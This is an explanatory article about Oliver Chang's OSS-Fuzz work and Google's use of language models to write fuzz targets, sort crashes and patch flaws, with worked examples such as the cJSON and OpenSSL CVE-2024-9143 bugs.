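# Oliver Chang on AI-assisted fuzzing and software vulnerabilities found by AI

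## Oliver Chang, OSS-Fuzz and how fuzzing finds software flaws

Oliver Chang is a Google engineer in Sydney who leads OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously tests open-source software for security flaws. It uses fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. Fuzzing is almost entirely automated, but for each part of a program someone must first write a fuzz target, a short piece of code that passes the generated input to the function being tested. Since 2023, Chang's team has also used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to write fuzz targets. Some of these targets have exposed new flaws in widely used software, including OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web.

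Chang was a security engineer on Google's Chrome browser when OSS-Fuzz launched in December 2016, and he and four colleagues signed the launch post, Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016). OSS-Fuzz runs on ClusterFuzz, an older Google system that operates fuzzers on many machines, sorts the crashes and files the reports. *ClusterFuzz* (2019), a talk by Abhishek Arya and Chang at the Black Hat Europe security conference, introduced Chang as lead developer of ClusterFuzz and technical lead of OSS-Fuzz. He also went on to lead OSV.dev, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software.

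According to his biography for the RSA Conference, another security event, Chang started both OSS-Fuzz and OSV.dev. He shares the credit for OSS-Fuzz with Arya, who founded ClusterFuzz, the system underneath it. Arya's speaker biography for the NDSS security symposium lists OSS-Fuzz among the things he built. The two biographies probably describe the same team's work. Chang led the engineering, and Arya later headed Google's open-source security team. Arya, Chang and colleagues (2019) released ClusterFuzz's code to everyone in *Open sourcing ClusterFuzz*, after Google had spent eight years developing it.

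OSV.dev grew out of the same work. A known vulnerability usually has a public identifier, called a CVE, but the CVE entry often does not match the version numbers that open-source projects use. People who depend on a library therefore cannot easily tell whether their copy has the flaw. Chang and Kim Lewandowski described a remedy in Google's *Launching OSV* (2021). OSV identifies the code change that introduced a flaw and the one that fixed it, then uses them to work out every affected version. Its first data came from OSS-Fuzz and covered thousands of vulnerabilities in more than 380 projects.

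### From a fuzz target to a crash report

Suppose a library written in C contains this small function, invented here as an example:

```c
int read_message(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size < 3) return -1;
    if (data[0] != 'H') return -1;
    if (data[1] != 'I') return -1;
    int length = data[2];        /* the length the sender claims */
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
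        sum += data[3 + i];      /* nobody compared length with size */
    return sum;
}
```

A valid message consists of the letters HI, one byte giving the length of the text, and the text itself. The function adds up the bytes of the text as a simple checksum. If the text is "mail" but the length byte is 200 instead of 4, the loop reads 196 bytes of memory past the end of the message, which C does not prevent.

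A fuzzer cannot call the function by itself, so a developer writes a fuzz target:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    read_message(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

Real fuzz targets can be almost this short, though many have to set up much of the library before they can call anything useful in it. The developer then compiles the program with two kinds of extra instructions. One kind records which parts of the code run, and the other, a sanitizer, checks for errors as the program runs. Arya and Chang estimate that this roughly halves the program's speed.

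*Beyond the Coverage Plateau* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2023), which Chang co-wrote, breaks the fuzzer's work into a loop of five steps. The fuzzer picks a sample input from a stored collection, alters it to make many new ones, and runs the program on each. If an input makes the program do something new, such as take a branch no earlier input had taken, the fuzzer adds that input to the collection. If the program misbehaves, the fuzzer saves the input that caused the problem and prepares a report.

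Keeping the inputs that reach new code greatly reduces the number of attempts a fuzzer needs. Suppose the collection starts with one useless message that begins with XX. A byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guessed blindly at both opening letters would need about 65,000 attempts on average. With coverage feedback, it can find the H first, because an H lets the program reach the next line and the fuzzer then saves that input and builds on it. Finding the letters one at a time takes about 512 attempts, if the fuzzer alters the right byte each time. For a four-letter opening, the same calculation gives about four billion attempts without feedback and about a thousand with it. Once the fuzzer has HI in place, it only has to alter the length byte, and 251 of the 256 possible values send the loop out of bounds.

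Without a sanitizer, the program would most likely return a wrong sum and carry on, and nobody would notice. AddressSanitizer, which OSS-Fuzz used from the start, marks the memory around each block as forbidden, checks every read and write, and stops the program at the first bad one. It then prints the kind of error and the line of code responsible. The launch post described an error in FreeType, a library that displays text on over a billion devices. A fuzzer caught FreeType reading two bytes beyond a block of memory hours after a developer had changed the source, and the printout pointed to line 1556 of one file. The maintainer fixed the error and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix within a day.

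A fuzzer that can crash a program once will often crash it thousands of times in the same way, so ClusterFuzz merges duplicates before reporting a crash. It identifies them by comparing the type of crash and the three most informative functions running at the time. It then reduces the input to the smallest version that still triggers the crash. To find the change that introduced the flaw, it tests the input on older builds, halving the range each time. About 40% of OSS-Fuzz's finds in 2019 were regressions, meaning errors that a change had introduced into code that worked before. With rare exceptions, ClusterFuzz reports only crashes that it can reproduce. Arya and Chang advised assuming that an attacker could exploit any memory corruption, because deep analysis of how dangerous each crash was would not scale.

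The report goes privately to the project's maintainers. After they change the code, ClusterFuzz runs the input again and closes the report if the crash is gone. According to Google's *Architecture*, the report becomes public when ClusterFuzz verifies the fix or 90 days after filing, whichever comes first. Maintainers who have a patch scheduled can get 14 more days under Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines*.

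The invented function contains the same mistake that caused Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that researchers disclosed in April 2014. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short "heartbeat" message to check that the connection was still alive, and the other computer sent the same text back. Each message included a length for the text, but OpenSSL did not compare it with the length of the text it received. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent up to 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or private encryption keys. Because OpenSSL was a shared library, the missing check exposed servers all over the world at once. In Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023), the OSS-Fuzz team cited Heartbleed as proof that bugs automated fuzzing could easily find can do devastating harm.

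### What OSS-Fuzz has found

OSS-Fuzz had found 150 bugs by its launch. Five months later, *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reported that the service covered 47 projects, processed 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By the end of 2019, it covered over 250 projects and had found more than 3,500 vulnerabilities, of which developers had fixed 91.4%. ClusterFuzz was then running a total of 5,000 fuzzers on 25,000 processor cores for OSS-Fuzz and Google's own software.

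Google's latest specific total is from May 2025, when its project page, *OSS-Fuzz*, said the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Google has been vaguer since then, with Kilian and Ingram's *From Finding to Fixing* (July 2026) giving only "tens of thousands of bugs". In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), researchers outside the team counted 72,660 reports in the public issue tracker, 56,173 of them marked as fixed. The figure of 1,000 projects is also out of date, since *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) counted 1,311 under continuous fuzzing in September 2025.

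That last study also gives a reason not to treat the totals as a measure of how safe the software has become. Only 563 of the 1,311 projects (43%) had at least ten recorded bugs. Some of the others had only just joined. But when a project had been fuzzed for a long time and turned up almost no bugs, the researchers thought a faulty set-up or a shallow fuzz target was a more likely explanation than bug-free code.

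### The shortage of fuzz targets

In their 2019 talk, Arya and Chang said that ClusterFuzz automated everything in the life of a bug except writing the fuzz targets and fixing the flaws. More processors could not make up for missing targets, so their answer was to teach developers to write fuzz targets as routinely as ordinary tests. In August 2023, the OSS-Fuzz team reported that fuzzing still reached only around 30% of a project's code on average. New fuzz targets still had to come from people who knew the project, and those people were often volunteers.

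Chang had already worked on finding out what held the fuzzers back. In 2022 Chang, Emamdoost and colleagues, in *Introducing Fuzz Introspector, an OpenSSF Tool to Improve Fuzzing Coverage* (2022), released a program that compares the code a fuzz target could reach with the code that actually ran. It lists the "blockers", the points where fuzzing stops short of some further part of the program, and suggests new fuzz targets. (OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry group.)

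In a 2023 study, Gao and colleagues used Fuzz Introspector to examine whether running a fuzzer for longer would be enough to increase its coverage, which is known to climb quickly and then level off. In a competition that year, fuzzers running on LibPNG, the reference library for PNG images, stopped gaining coverage within about 14 hours. The researchers traced the blockers that the tool listed for LibPNG and for iGraph, a library for analysing networks, back through the source code. After removing duplicates, they had 34. In 21 of these, or 61.7%, the obstacle did not depend on the input, so no amount of further fuzzing with the same fuzz target would get past it. Only three clearly depended on the input. The rest included memory allocation failures that could have either cause, and three places that other fuzz targets had reached.

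One of the LibPNG cases shows how this happens. A PNG file consists of blocks of data called chunks, and the library can handle chunks of unknown type if the calling program first turns that feature on. The library's only fuzz target never did this, so none of the inputs that fuzzers had built up over more than six years had run that code. The researchers got the code to run by writing a second fuzz target that used a simpler entry point to the library. In iGraph, a fuzz target always supplied a graph with directed links, so it did not test the code for undirected links.

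Two libraries are a small sample, and Gao and colleagues presented the result as preliminary. They confirmed with a data-tracking tool that the LibPNG blockers did not depend on the input, but compilation problems kept them from doing the same for iGraph. They also left OpenSSL out of the percentages after analysing 34 of its 156 blockers. The finding still fits well with the low average coverage. The first author, who had a master's degree in information technology and no earlier knowledge of the libraries, needed three months at four hours a day for the manual analysis.

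Fuzz targets also need upkeep because the projects around them change. At the end of July 2025, the checks described in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) raised 62 alerts for coverage errors, 37 for fuzz targets that were no longer available and 13 for falling coverage. ("Harness" is another word for a fuzz target.) Some fuzz targets also contain mistakes. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, which summarizes an audit of 586 fuzz targets in OSS-Fuzz, lists 53 proposed repairs, 45 of which the projects had accepted or the auditors had verified.

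In 2017 Google began offering between $1,000 and $20,000 to people who brought a project into OSS-Fuzz. Over the next five years it paid more than $600,000 to about 65 contributors, roughly $9,000 each. The team raised the maximum to $30,000 per project in February 2023, according to Google's *Taking the next step* (2023). Chang hoped that "stronger incentives" would bring in critical projects faster, according to a ZDNET report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Expands Open Source Bounties, Will Soon Support Javascript Fuzzing Too*. Under Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules*, a contributor can also earn up to $1,000 for each 10% increase in a project's line coverage, with a limit of $5,000.

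A fuzz target is easier to judge than a written bug report because anyone can run it and measure what it adds. That advantage has grown. Markovic reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) that in October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in a separate bounty for its own open-source software, because automated submissions had surged and most were invalid. Google sent researchers to other schemes, including the Patch Rewards Program, which covers the payments for fuzzing.

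Money could do little to reduce the work. In August 2023 the team estimated that covering a single small library thoroughly would take a person at least a day, and that doing the same for every project in OSS-Fuzz would take several years. Automating this step was an old ambition. In *A New Chapter for OSS-Fuzz* (2018), Ruhstaller and Chang invited more projects to join and offered some of them sample fuzz targets from "new technology that understands how library APIs are used appropriately". An API is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. But FUDGE, a Google tool of that generation, had to learn from code that already used the library, and in 2023 the researchers knew of no such code in the LibPNG project for the library's simpler entry point. A language model is trained on a great deal of other people's code, and in 2023 the team began to test whether one could write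 the missing targets.

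## Language models that write fuzz targets: the results of 2023 and 2024

In the first experiment, which Google described in August 2023, a language model wrote fuzz targets, a job that had always needed a person who knew the project. The OSS-Fuzz team built a framework that connected OSS-Fuzz to one of Google's models. Fuzz Introspector first picked out a part of a project that looked worth testing and that the existing fuzz targets barely covered. The framework put the details into a prompt, and the model wrote a fuzz target. If the target did not compile, the framework sent the compiler's error messages back to the model to correct it. Once a target compiled, the framework ran it and measured any change in code coverage.

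At first the model's code did not compile. After the team reworked its prompts several times, projects gained between 1.5% and 31% in coverage. The top figure matches the gain for tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, whose line coverage rose from 38% to 69% without any help from the team. Google illustrated this gain with five generated fuzz targets, each for a different part of the library. It did not say how many projects it had tried, so little can be inferred from the range about the gain for a typical project.

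In OpenSSL, the model wrote a working fuzz target for code that no earlier target had reached, and the target exposed CVE-2022-3602, a vulnerability that was already public. Rediscovering a known flaw shows that the target runs the right code in a way that can trigger a real error. It is weaker evidence that the method would find unknown flaws, and the model's training data might have included a description of this one.

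### OSS-Fuzz-Gen and its first new flaws

In January 2024 Google released the framework, now called OSS-Fuzz-Gen, as open-source software. By then the team had tried it on more than 300 C and C++ projects and increased coverage in 160 of them, by 29% at most. The project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *oss-fuzz-gen*, gives the figures as 297 projects and more than 1,300 test cases. The method therefore did not increase coverage in almost half of the projects. Large gains were also rare. In the project's list of its best results on GitHub, as of July 2024, tinyxml2 came first with 29.84%, and the sixteenth project had gained only 10.84%.

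The project's citation file lists Dongge Liu first and Chang second, followed by two more Google engineers and one from NVIDIA. Chang also wrote some of the code, with 58 of 742 changes in a later count, compared with 288 for David Korczynski and 158 for Liu.

The new fuzz targets exposed two previously unknown vulnerabilities, one in libplist and one in cJSON, although OSS-Fuzz had been testing both libraries for years. cJSON reads JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. The input that triggered the flaw was `{"1":1,`, which breaks off after the comma. cJSON skipped the comma and read the next byte, where another entry should have started. Text in C normally ends with a zero byte, which is harmless to read. But `cJSON_ParseWithLength` lets the calling program state the length of the text instead, so there may be no zero byte at the end. In that case, cJSON read memory past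 the end of the text.

The fix, shown in GitCode's *CVE-2023-53154.patch* (2025), makes cJSON check that something follows the comma. The flaw was minor, with a severity score of 2.9 out of 10 in OSV's *CVE-2023-53154* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database that Chang founded.

### Why covered code can still hide flaws

Google discussed cJSON again in *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (November 2024) because a person had already written a fuzz target for the function that contained the flaw. Coverage records that a line ran, but not which values it handled or what state the program was in. A fuzz target that always put a zero byte at the end of its text could run cJSON's comma-handling code millions of times without an error, and a coverage report would mark those lines as tested. Similarly, a correct message to the `read_message` function from the previous section, such as "mail" with a length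 of 4, runs every line of the faulty loop and does no harm.

Google therefore argued that even well-covered code needs new kinds of fuzz targets, since different settings can bring out different bugs. More evidence came in July 2026, when Rogers's *33 Vulnerabilities in cJSON* listed security issues he had found with a mixture of AI, manual fuzzing and reading the code. Some require an unusual combination of calls. One occurs when a program applies a list of changes to a document that contains the list itself, so that cJSON deletes an instruction and then tries to read what comes after it. A fuzz target that always keeps the document and the list separate will miss this bug, however many lines it covers.

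Twenty of the 33 are logic errors, most of which silently lose data or change the wrong part of a document. A sanitizer that watches for memory errors does not detect them. People had already reported several of these issues to the project, sometimes years earlier, but nobody had fixed them.

### Better prompts and a developer's routine

After the January release, the model still could not produce a working fuzz target for many of the projects. The team made two main changes. It gave the model more information about each project, and it had the model follow a developer's whole routine of writing a fuzz target, testing it, fixing it and then investigating the crashes.

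The first change addressed the model's habit of inventing details that it did not know. The team built an index of the projects in OSS-Fuzz, so that the framework could automatically add function and data-type definitions, existing tests and examples of use to each prompt. One prompt that Google published asks for a fuzz target for `buffer_append_base64_decode`. This function decodes base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary text, and adds the result to a block of memory called a buffer. The prompt contains the following information:

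- **The function's signature**, which lists the four things a caller must supply: a buffer, the text, its length and the base64 alphabet in use.
- **The function's source code**, which shows how it calculates the space it needs. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes of data, so the function reserves three bytes for every four characters, and three more to be safe.
- **The source code of other functions that call it**, which the model can use as a guide to setting up the buffer correctly.

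Fuzzing could reveal a mistake in the space calculation, but the fuzz target has to prepare the buffer properly and pass the true length of the text. Otherwise the program may crash because of a mistake in the fuzz target. A model given only the function's name would have to guess these requirements.

The model still made mistakes with better prompts, and the second change gave it more chances to correct them. One of its fuzz targets for a web library used a data type, `MultiPartFile`, that the compiler could not find in the library. The framework sent the model this error and several others, and the model fixed them.

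Code that compiles can still be wrong, so the framework next runs the fuzz target for a short time. If it crashes at once, the fuzz target is probably at fault. One fuzz target for SQLite, a widely used database, called `sqlite3_blob_open`, which gives a program access to a large piece of data stored in a table. The target had never created a table, so the call failed, and the program crashed when it tried to use the missing result. The model identified the cause and added a command to create the table first. Without that repair, a longer run would have kept producing the same useless crash. The fuzz target goes on to a long run only after this stage, and the model then also helps to judge any crashes.

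Outside research supports both changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Are They?*, asked five language models to write fuzz targets for 86 functions from 30 C projects, and tested 736,430 of the targets. When the prompt contained little more than the function's name, the models succeeded with about 10% of the functions. The best method succeeded with 91%. It gave the models more information, sent their errors back to them and repeated the process many times. Examples of code that used the function helped considerably, while documentation helped less. The researchers also adapted some of their methods for checking and repairing fuzz targets to work in OSS-Fuzz-Gen.

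The 91% is a generous measure, because a function counted as a success if even one attempt worked. For 71% of the functions, the models needed at least five rounds. No method worked for five of the functions, some of which needed a network server or client running at the same time. In 24-hour trials, the generated fuzz targets did about as well as the ones already in OSS-Fuzz. However, the generated targets tended to call as few of a library's functions as possible, which limits the behaviour they can test.

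### The results of November 2024

By November 2024, OSS-Fuzz-Gen had increased coverage in 272 projects, up from 160 in January. The new fuzz targets ran more than 370,000 lines of code that fuzzing had not reached before, an average of about 1,360 per project.

In Google's most striking example, coverage of one project rose from 77 lines to 5,434, an increase of about 7,000%. The project is listed in the results table as oneDNN, a library for neural networks. The old fuzz targets were compiled with only 210 lines of oneDNN's code, so most of the 5,434 lines were not part of the earlier test. According to a note under the table, extra code of this kind can produce very high percentages. Some of the table's other figures are inconsistent. For the program usbguard, the old fuzz targets are listed as covering 20,979 lines, but the program's total length is listed as 3,564. The number of newly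 covered lines is therefore a better guide than the percentages.

The new fuzz targets had also exposed 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. A slightly later version of the bug table contains 30 entries. Nineteen are out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory it should not, as in the cJSON case. Only four, including one in OpenSSL, involve out-of-bounds writes, which are often more dangerous because they can let an attacker change what a program does.

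### The flaw in OpenSSL

The OpenSSL vulnerability, CVE-2024-9143, was in code for elliptic curve cryptography, a common method of encrypting and signing data. One variety treats numbers as polynomials, sums of powers of *x* in which each power is either present or absent. When a result is too large, OpenSSL uses a fixed polynomial to reduce it.

OpenSSL first stores this fixed polynomial as a binary number. For example, *x*⁴ + *x* + 1 becomes 10011, where each 1 marks a power that is present. OpenSSL then converts the number into a list of the powers, here 4, 1, 0. The last entry is 0 because the final 1 in the polynomial is *x*⁰. The reduction function relies on finding that 0 at the end of the list.

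OpenSSL did not check that the list of exponents included 0. *Harden BN_GF2m_poly2arr against misuse* (Dukhovni, 2024), the patch that fixed the flaw, included a test with the binary number 11110010, which produces the list 7, 6, 5, 4, 1. Given a list without a 0, the function could read and write memory outside its bounds. The main repair changed a single line so that OpenSSL rejects any polynomial whose binary number is even, because only odd numbers produce a list with a 0. The patch also limited the size of the polynomial so that an attacker could not tie up the processor with an enormous one.

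The OSS-Fuzz-Gen team reported the flaw on 16 September 2024, and Dukhovni's patch is dated three days later. OpenSSL (2024) published its advisory and the fix on 16 October. It rated the severity as low and left the fix for the next regular release. An attacker would need to find a program that accepted an unusual polynomial from outside, and OpenSSL knew of no standard protocol that allowed this. The format used in website certificates cannot express the dangerous values. However, OpenSSL said it could not easily rule out an attacker running code on a victim's computer.

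Others rated the flaw as more severe. The Hacker News (2024) called it medium-severity, with a score of 4.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for vulnerabilities. SUSE, a Linux company, gave it 7.0. Kunz (2024) asked OpenSSL and SUSE about the difference and posted their answers to a security mailing list. OpenSSL considers how likely an attack is, and in this case one was extremely unlikely. SUSE had applied the standard formula, which gives likelihood little weight. For most users OpenSSL's rating is more informative, because it reflects how programs use the code.

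Google estimated that the flaw had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades. OpenSSL's advisory does not give the date the flaw first appeared, but lists every version branch from 1.0.2 to 3.3 as vulnerable.

### What "found with AI" means

Google said that each of the 26 vulnerabilities "was found with AI", and it described the OpenSSL flaw as one of the first vulnerabilities in critical software discovered by language models. The second description overstates the model's role. The model wrote and corrected the fuzz target. An ordinary fuzzer then produced the input that caused the error, and a sanitizer detected the error. People reviewed the crashes before the team reported them. The model only had to write code that let the fuzzer choose a polynomial, which it could do without noticing that OpenSSL had failed to check the polynomial.

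Chang described the result more modestly in a post on 21 October 2024, which Intruder's *CVE-2024-9143* (2024) preserves. He said OSS-Fuzz-Gen had found the flaw and called it "a pretty proud example" of how language models could extend fuzzing coverage.

It is also unclear which model wrote the fuzz targets. SC World's *Google’s AI-powered fuzzing tool discovers 26 new vulnerabilities* reported that code-bison, an early Google model for writing code, wrote them in all 26 cases. But for every flaw, including the one in OpenSSL, the project's bug table lists only "Vertex AI", a Google cloud service that offers many models. OSS-Fuzz-Gen could use code-bison through Vertex AI, but it also supported several versions of Gemini, Google's later family of models. The table is therefore consistent with SC World's report but does not confirm it. Whichever model was used, it dates from 2024 or earlier,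 so these results are a poor measure of what newer models can do.

Google also said that the existing fuzz targets, all written by people, could not have found the OpenSSL flaw. But a person could have written one that would. It had to pass a polynomial chosen by the fuzzer to one of OpenSSL's public functions, and the test in Dukhovni's patch calls that same function with a bad polynomial in a few lines of code. Dukhovni already knew what to look for when he wrote the test. But he also mentions in the patch that someone had reported a closely related problem earlier, so people had already paid some attention to this part of OpenSSL.

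Google did not report a comparison in which experienced engineers had the same functions and a similar amount of time, so its results don't show that the model could do something people could not. The clearer advantage is how much work the model can take on. It could attempt more than 1,300 test cases in a single experiment, including many that no volunteer had found time for. But every new fuzz target can also produce crashes, and someone has to work out which are real bugs.

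## From crash to fix: false alarms, automatic patches and the team's goals

Chang's team hoped to automate nearly all of this work, including sorting crashes. In Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023), Chang, Dongge Liu and Jonathan Metzman wanted OSS-Fuzz eventually to generate new fuzz targets continuously with "zero manual involvement", extend the method to languages such as Python and Java, and bring in new projects automatically. In November 2024 Google added that language models should triage crashes well enough to need no human review, write patches for the flaws, and work as agents, planning their own steps and using tools such as a compiler or a debugger.

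By late 2026 the team had met the goals for languages and agents. Trendshift's *A Framework for Fuzz Target Generation and Evaluation*, a copy of the project's description, lists Java and Python as well as C and C++. OSS-Fuzz-Gen had become a system of agents by 2025. But the coverage gains Google announced in 2024 were all in C and C++ projects.

According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, people still have to monitor each project's coverage and write new fuzz targets for the code that fuzzing misses, although agents might soon do this work. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram still listed the upkeep of fuzz targets as one of the burdens on maintainers, and they directed new projects to Google's standard onboarding process. Triage and patching are more automated, but people still check the results of both.

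### Who caused the crash?

In 2024, Google illustrated triage with a crash in snappy, a data compression library. AddressSanitizer had stopped the program when snappy's own code read memory that the program had already released. The framework gave the model the crash report, the fuzz target and the relevant snappy code, with a prompt to determine whether the target or snappy was at fault.

The model correctly attributed the crash to the fuzz target. The target had split the input into pieces and passed snappy the location of each one, but it released the pieces before snappy read them. Anyone who looked only at the line where the program stopped would have blamed snappy.

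A single correct answer is weak evidence of how often the model is right. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested triage on a much larger scale. Chang co-wrote the paper, which also contains the first academic description of how OSS-Fuzz-Gen works.

False crashes are common in OSS-Fuzz-Gen because of the functions it chooses. Many projects already have fuzz targets for their public functions, which other programs call, and the code that fuzzing misses often lies deeper. OSS-Fuzz-Gen therefore calls the inner functions directly. This means the fuzzer doesn't have to reach them through the outer functions, but it also skips any checks that the outer functions make.

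The paper's example comes from LibRaw, a library that reads unprocessed photographs from digital cameras. In simplified form, one of its inner functions works like this:

```c
int decode_plane(void *p) {
    Image *img = p;        /* trusts that p is a real Image */
    for (int row = 0; row < img->rows; row++)
        decode_tile(&img->tiles[row]);
    return 0;
}
```

In normal use, other LibRaw functions read the photograph and build the `Image` record before this one runs. The generated fuzz target instead passed up to 2,048 random bytes as the record. The function treats some of those bytes as the number of rows and others as the address of the image data, so it soon tries to read from an invalid address. If the input is shorter than an `Image` record, the function also reads past the end of the input. No photograph could cause these crashes as long as every caller builds the record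 properly.

### Six agents

OSS-Fuzz-Gen already had four agents, and Amusuo and colleagues added two more.

| Agent | Job | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Prototyper | Writes the first version of a fuzz target | Compiler, code search |
| Enhancer | Revises the target after each run | Compiler, code search |
| Coverage Analyzer | Suggests ways to reach more code | Code search |
| Crash Analyzer | Decides whether the target or the project caused a crash | Code search, debugger |
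| Function Analyzer (new) | Works out how to call the function correctly | Code search, function lookup |
| Crash Validation agent (new) | Checks whether a crash could happen in normal use | Code search, function lookup |

The agents keep running and revising a fuzz target until they find what looks like a real bug, coverage stops rising, or they reach the maximum number of rounds.

Before the Prototyper writes anything, the Function Analyzer looks at how the rest of the project calls the function and turns this into a list of rules. For the LibRaw function, the rules included passing a real image record and running a particular setup function first. The other agents receive these rules in their prompts.

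The Crash Validation agent runs last and examines only the crashes that the Crash Analyzer has attributed to the project. It traces the calls back towards the points where outside data enters the program and looks for any check that would have stopped the bad input. If it finds one, it rejects the crash and suggests a fix for the fuzz target.

Strict rules alone could have prevented more false crashes, but they would also have hidden real bugs. For example, a rule that all text must end with a zero byte would have kept the fuzzer from finding the cJSON flaw.

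### How well the agents sort crashes

Amusuo and colleagues ran the system on 1,555 functions from 336 projects between July and September 2025, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each function got ten attempts, with up to five rounds of revision per attempt, and each fuzz target ran for five minutes.

The rules from the Function Analyzer reduced the number of crashes by only 4.8%, from 5,080 to 4,835. (The paper's table gives a total of 15.0%, but that figure adds up the percentages for three separate groups of functions.) Coverage stayed almost the same, so the drop did not come from testing less code.

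The share of fuzz targets that obeyed all the rules rose from 38.9% to 63.1%, as judged by Gemini. But of the 20 remaining crashes that the researchers examined, 16 had happened outside the code that the Function Analyzer had studied. A fuzz target usually has to call several functions to set up a test, and the agent had written rules for only one of them.

The system's own triage classified about 70% of the 4,835 crashes as false alarms. The Crash Validation agent then rejected between 57% and 65% of the crashes that the Crash Analyzer had attributed to the project, depending on the group of functions. Together, the two agents would leave about 12% of all crashes for a person to examine, which would save a great deal of work if the agents were usually right.

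The researchers reviewed 20 of the Crash Validation agent's analyses by hand and judged only ten of them reliable. Four of those ten concerned real bugs, which the team was preparing to report. Most of the faulty analyses gave the wrong location or cause for the crash, often because the Crash Analyzer had passed on a poor explanation. Twenty is a small sample, and an unreliable analysis can still reach the right verdict. The team would need to know how many real bugs the agent wrongly dismissed before it could stop reviewing crashes, and the researchers did not measure this.

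The researchers also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes, and it gave the same verdict every time for 68% of them. They took this as a sign of accuracy because other studies had found that consistent answers are more often correct. However, an agent that called every crash false would also be perfectly consistent, and 130 of this agent's stable verdicts were that the crash was false, while only six were that it was real.

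Some of the disagreements were about what counts as a bug. In one run, the agent accepted a crash because three public functions could trigger it. In another, it rejected the same crash because the project itself always used those functions correctly. For a library, accepting such a crash is often more useful, since other people's programs will call the public functions too.

The same problem affects an example that the researchers considered a success. The function `flexbuffers::GetRoot` reads the last two bytes of a block of data without checking that the block has at least two bytes. The agent rejected the crash because the project's own command-line tool checks the data first. The missing check is still a mistake, and a program that called the function on unchecked data could crash.

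Generating and refining a fuzz target with all six agents cost an average of $0.94 in model fees, including $0.08 for the two new agents. With ten attempts per function, this came to $43.50 per project. The figure excludes computing costs and the time people spend checking crashes. Researchr lists a later paper co-written by Chang, *Lessons from Mitigating False Positives in Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen*, as accepted for the industry track of FSE 2026, a software engineering conference.

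Other researchers have had the same problem. The system tested in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) produced 43 false crashes and 15 real ones. Its fuzz targets skipped necessary setup, released memory that the library still owned, or passed impossible values.

*FuzzAgent* (2026) reported better results. Its agents cut the share of false reports to 20.31%, compared with more than 94% for each of three other tools. The researchers then gave 20 of the agents' wrong verdicts to another model, GLM-5.2, which corrected 14 of them. These results cannot be compared directly with Google's because they come from different functions, but they suggest that better models will remove many of the errors. After hearing from the projects' maintainers, the researchers also dropped six reports that had passed all their checks. Even a very good model may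 not be able to tell from the code what a maintainer will accept as a bug.

### The "near-zero" false positive rate

Kilian and Ingram wrote that OSS-Fuzz delivers security bugs "with a near-zero false positive rate". They were describing the established service, which relies largely on fuzz targets that projects have already adopted and reports crashes only after reproducing them. The 70% in the 2025 study instead covers the raw output of newly generated fuzz targets, many of them aimed at inner functions, before anyone decides what to report.

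Even "near-zero" understates the rate of false positives. *ARVO* (2026), a study that rebuilt old vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, identified 1,519 reports as false positives because the saved input did not cause the expected crash, even in OSS-Fuzz's own stored copy of the program. Some crashes, for example, depended on timing and did not happen on every run.

The researchers also found real flaws that OSS-Fuzz had wrongly marked as fixed. In one case, the supposed fix had only edited a README file, which describes the project, and the flaw remained for about two years. OSS-Fuzz publishes a report once it marks a flaw as fixed, so anyone could have obtained the input that triggered this one.

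### From 15% to CodeMender

Google's first published attempt at automatic repair dates from January 2024. A pipeline prompted language models to fix each bug, tested the proposed fixes and passed the best one to a person for review. It resolved 15% of the bugs the researchers tried, according to a Google post that Dark Reading attributes to Liu, Chang, Jan Nowakowski and Jan Keller. Nowakowski and Keller (2024) wrote the technical report behind the figure, *AI-powered patching*, without Chang. They worked on bugs that sanitizers had detected. Meta (2025) noted that the dataset was Google's own, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how difficult the bugs were.

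Fuzzing makes automatic repair easier because every crash comes with an input that reproduces it. CodeRover-S, the agent in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024), runs that input against each patch it writes and tries again if the patch fails. An agent that works from a written bug report has to create such a test first, and the test may be wrong.

Passing this test does not prove that a patch is good. Suppose a fuzzer crashes the `read_message` function from the first section with the text "mail" and a length byte of 200. A patch that rejects only a length of 200 would stop that crash but leave 250 other values that make the function read past the end of the message. A patch that rejects every message would stop all the crashes but make the function useless. The right patch compares the claimed length with the number of bytes received.

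In July 2026 Google connected OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, an AI repair agent. CodeMender had already contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects when Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it the previous October. According to Kilian and Ingram, who announced the connection, OSS-Fuzz sends CodeMender the details of a crash and the surrounding source code. CodeMender investigates several possible causes in parallel, then writes a patch. The system checks that the patched program compiles, that the crash is gone and that the project's functional tests still pass. If the patch passes these checks, the system attaches it to the vulnerability report.

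The service covers only memory errors in C and C++ projects. Eligible projects receive patches by default but can opt out, and Google withholds patches from projects that restrict AI-written code. During the beta, Google engineers review each patch before a maintainer sees it, a step Kilian and Ingram called temporary.

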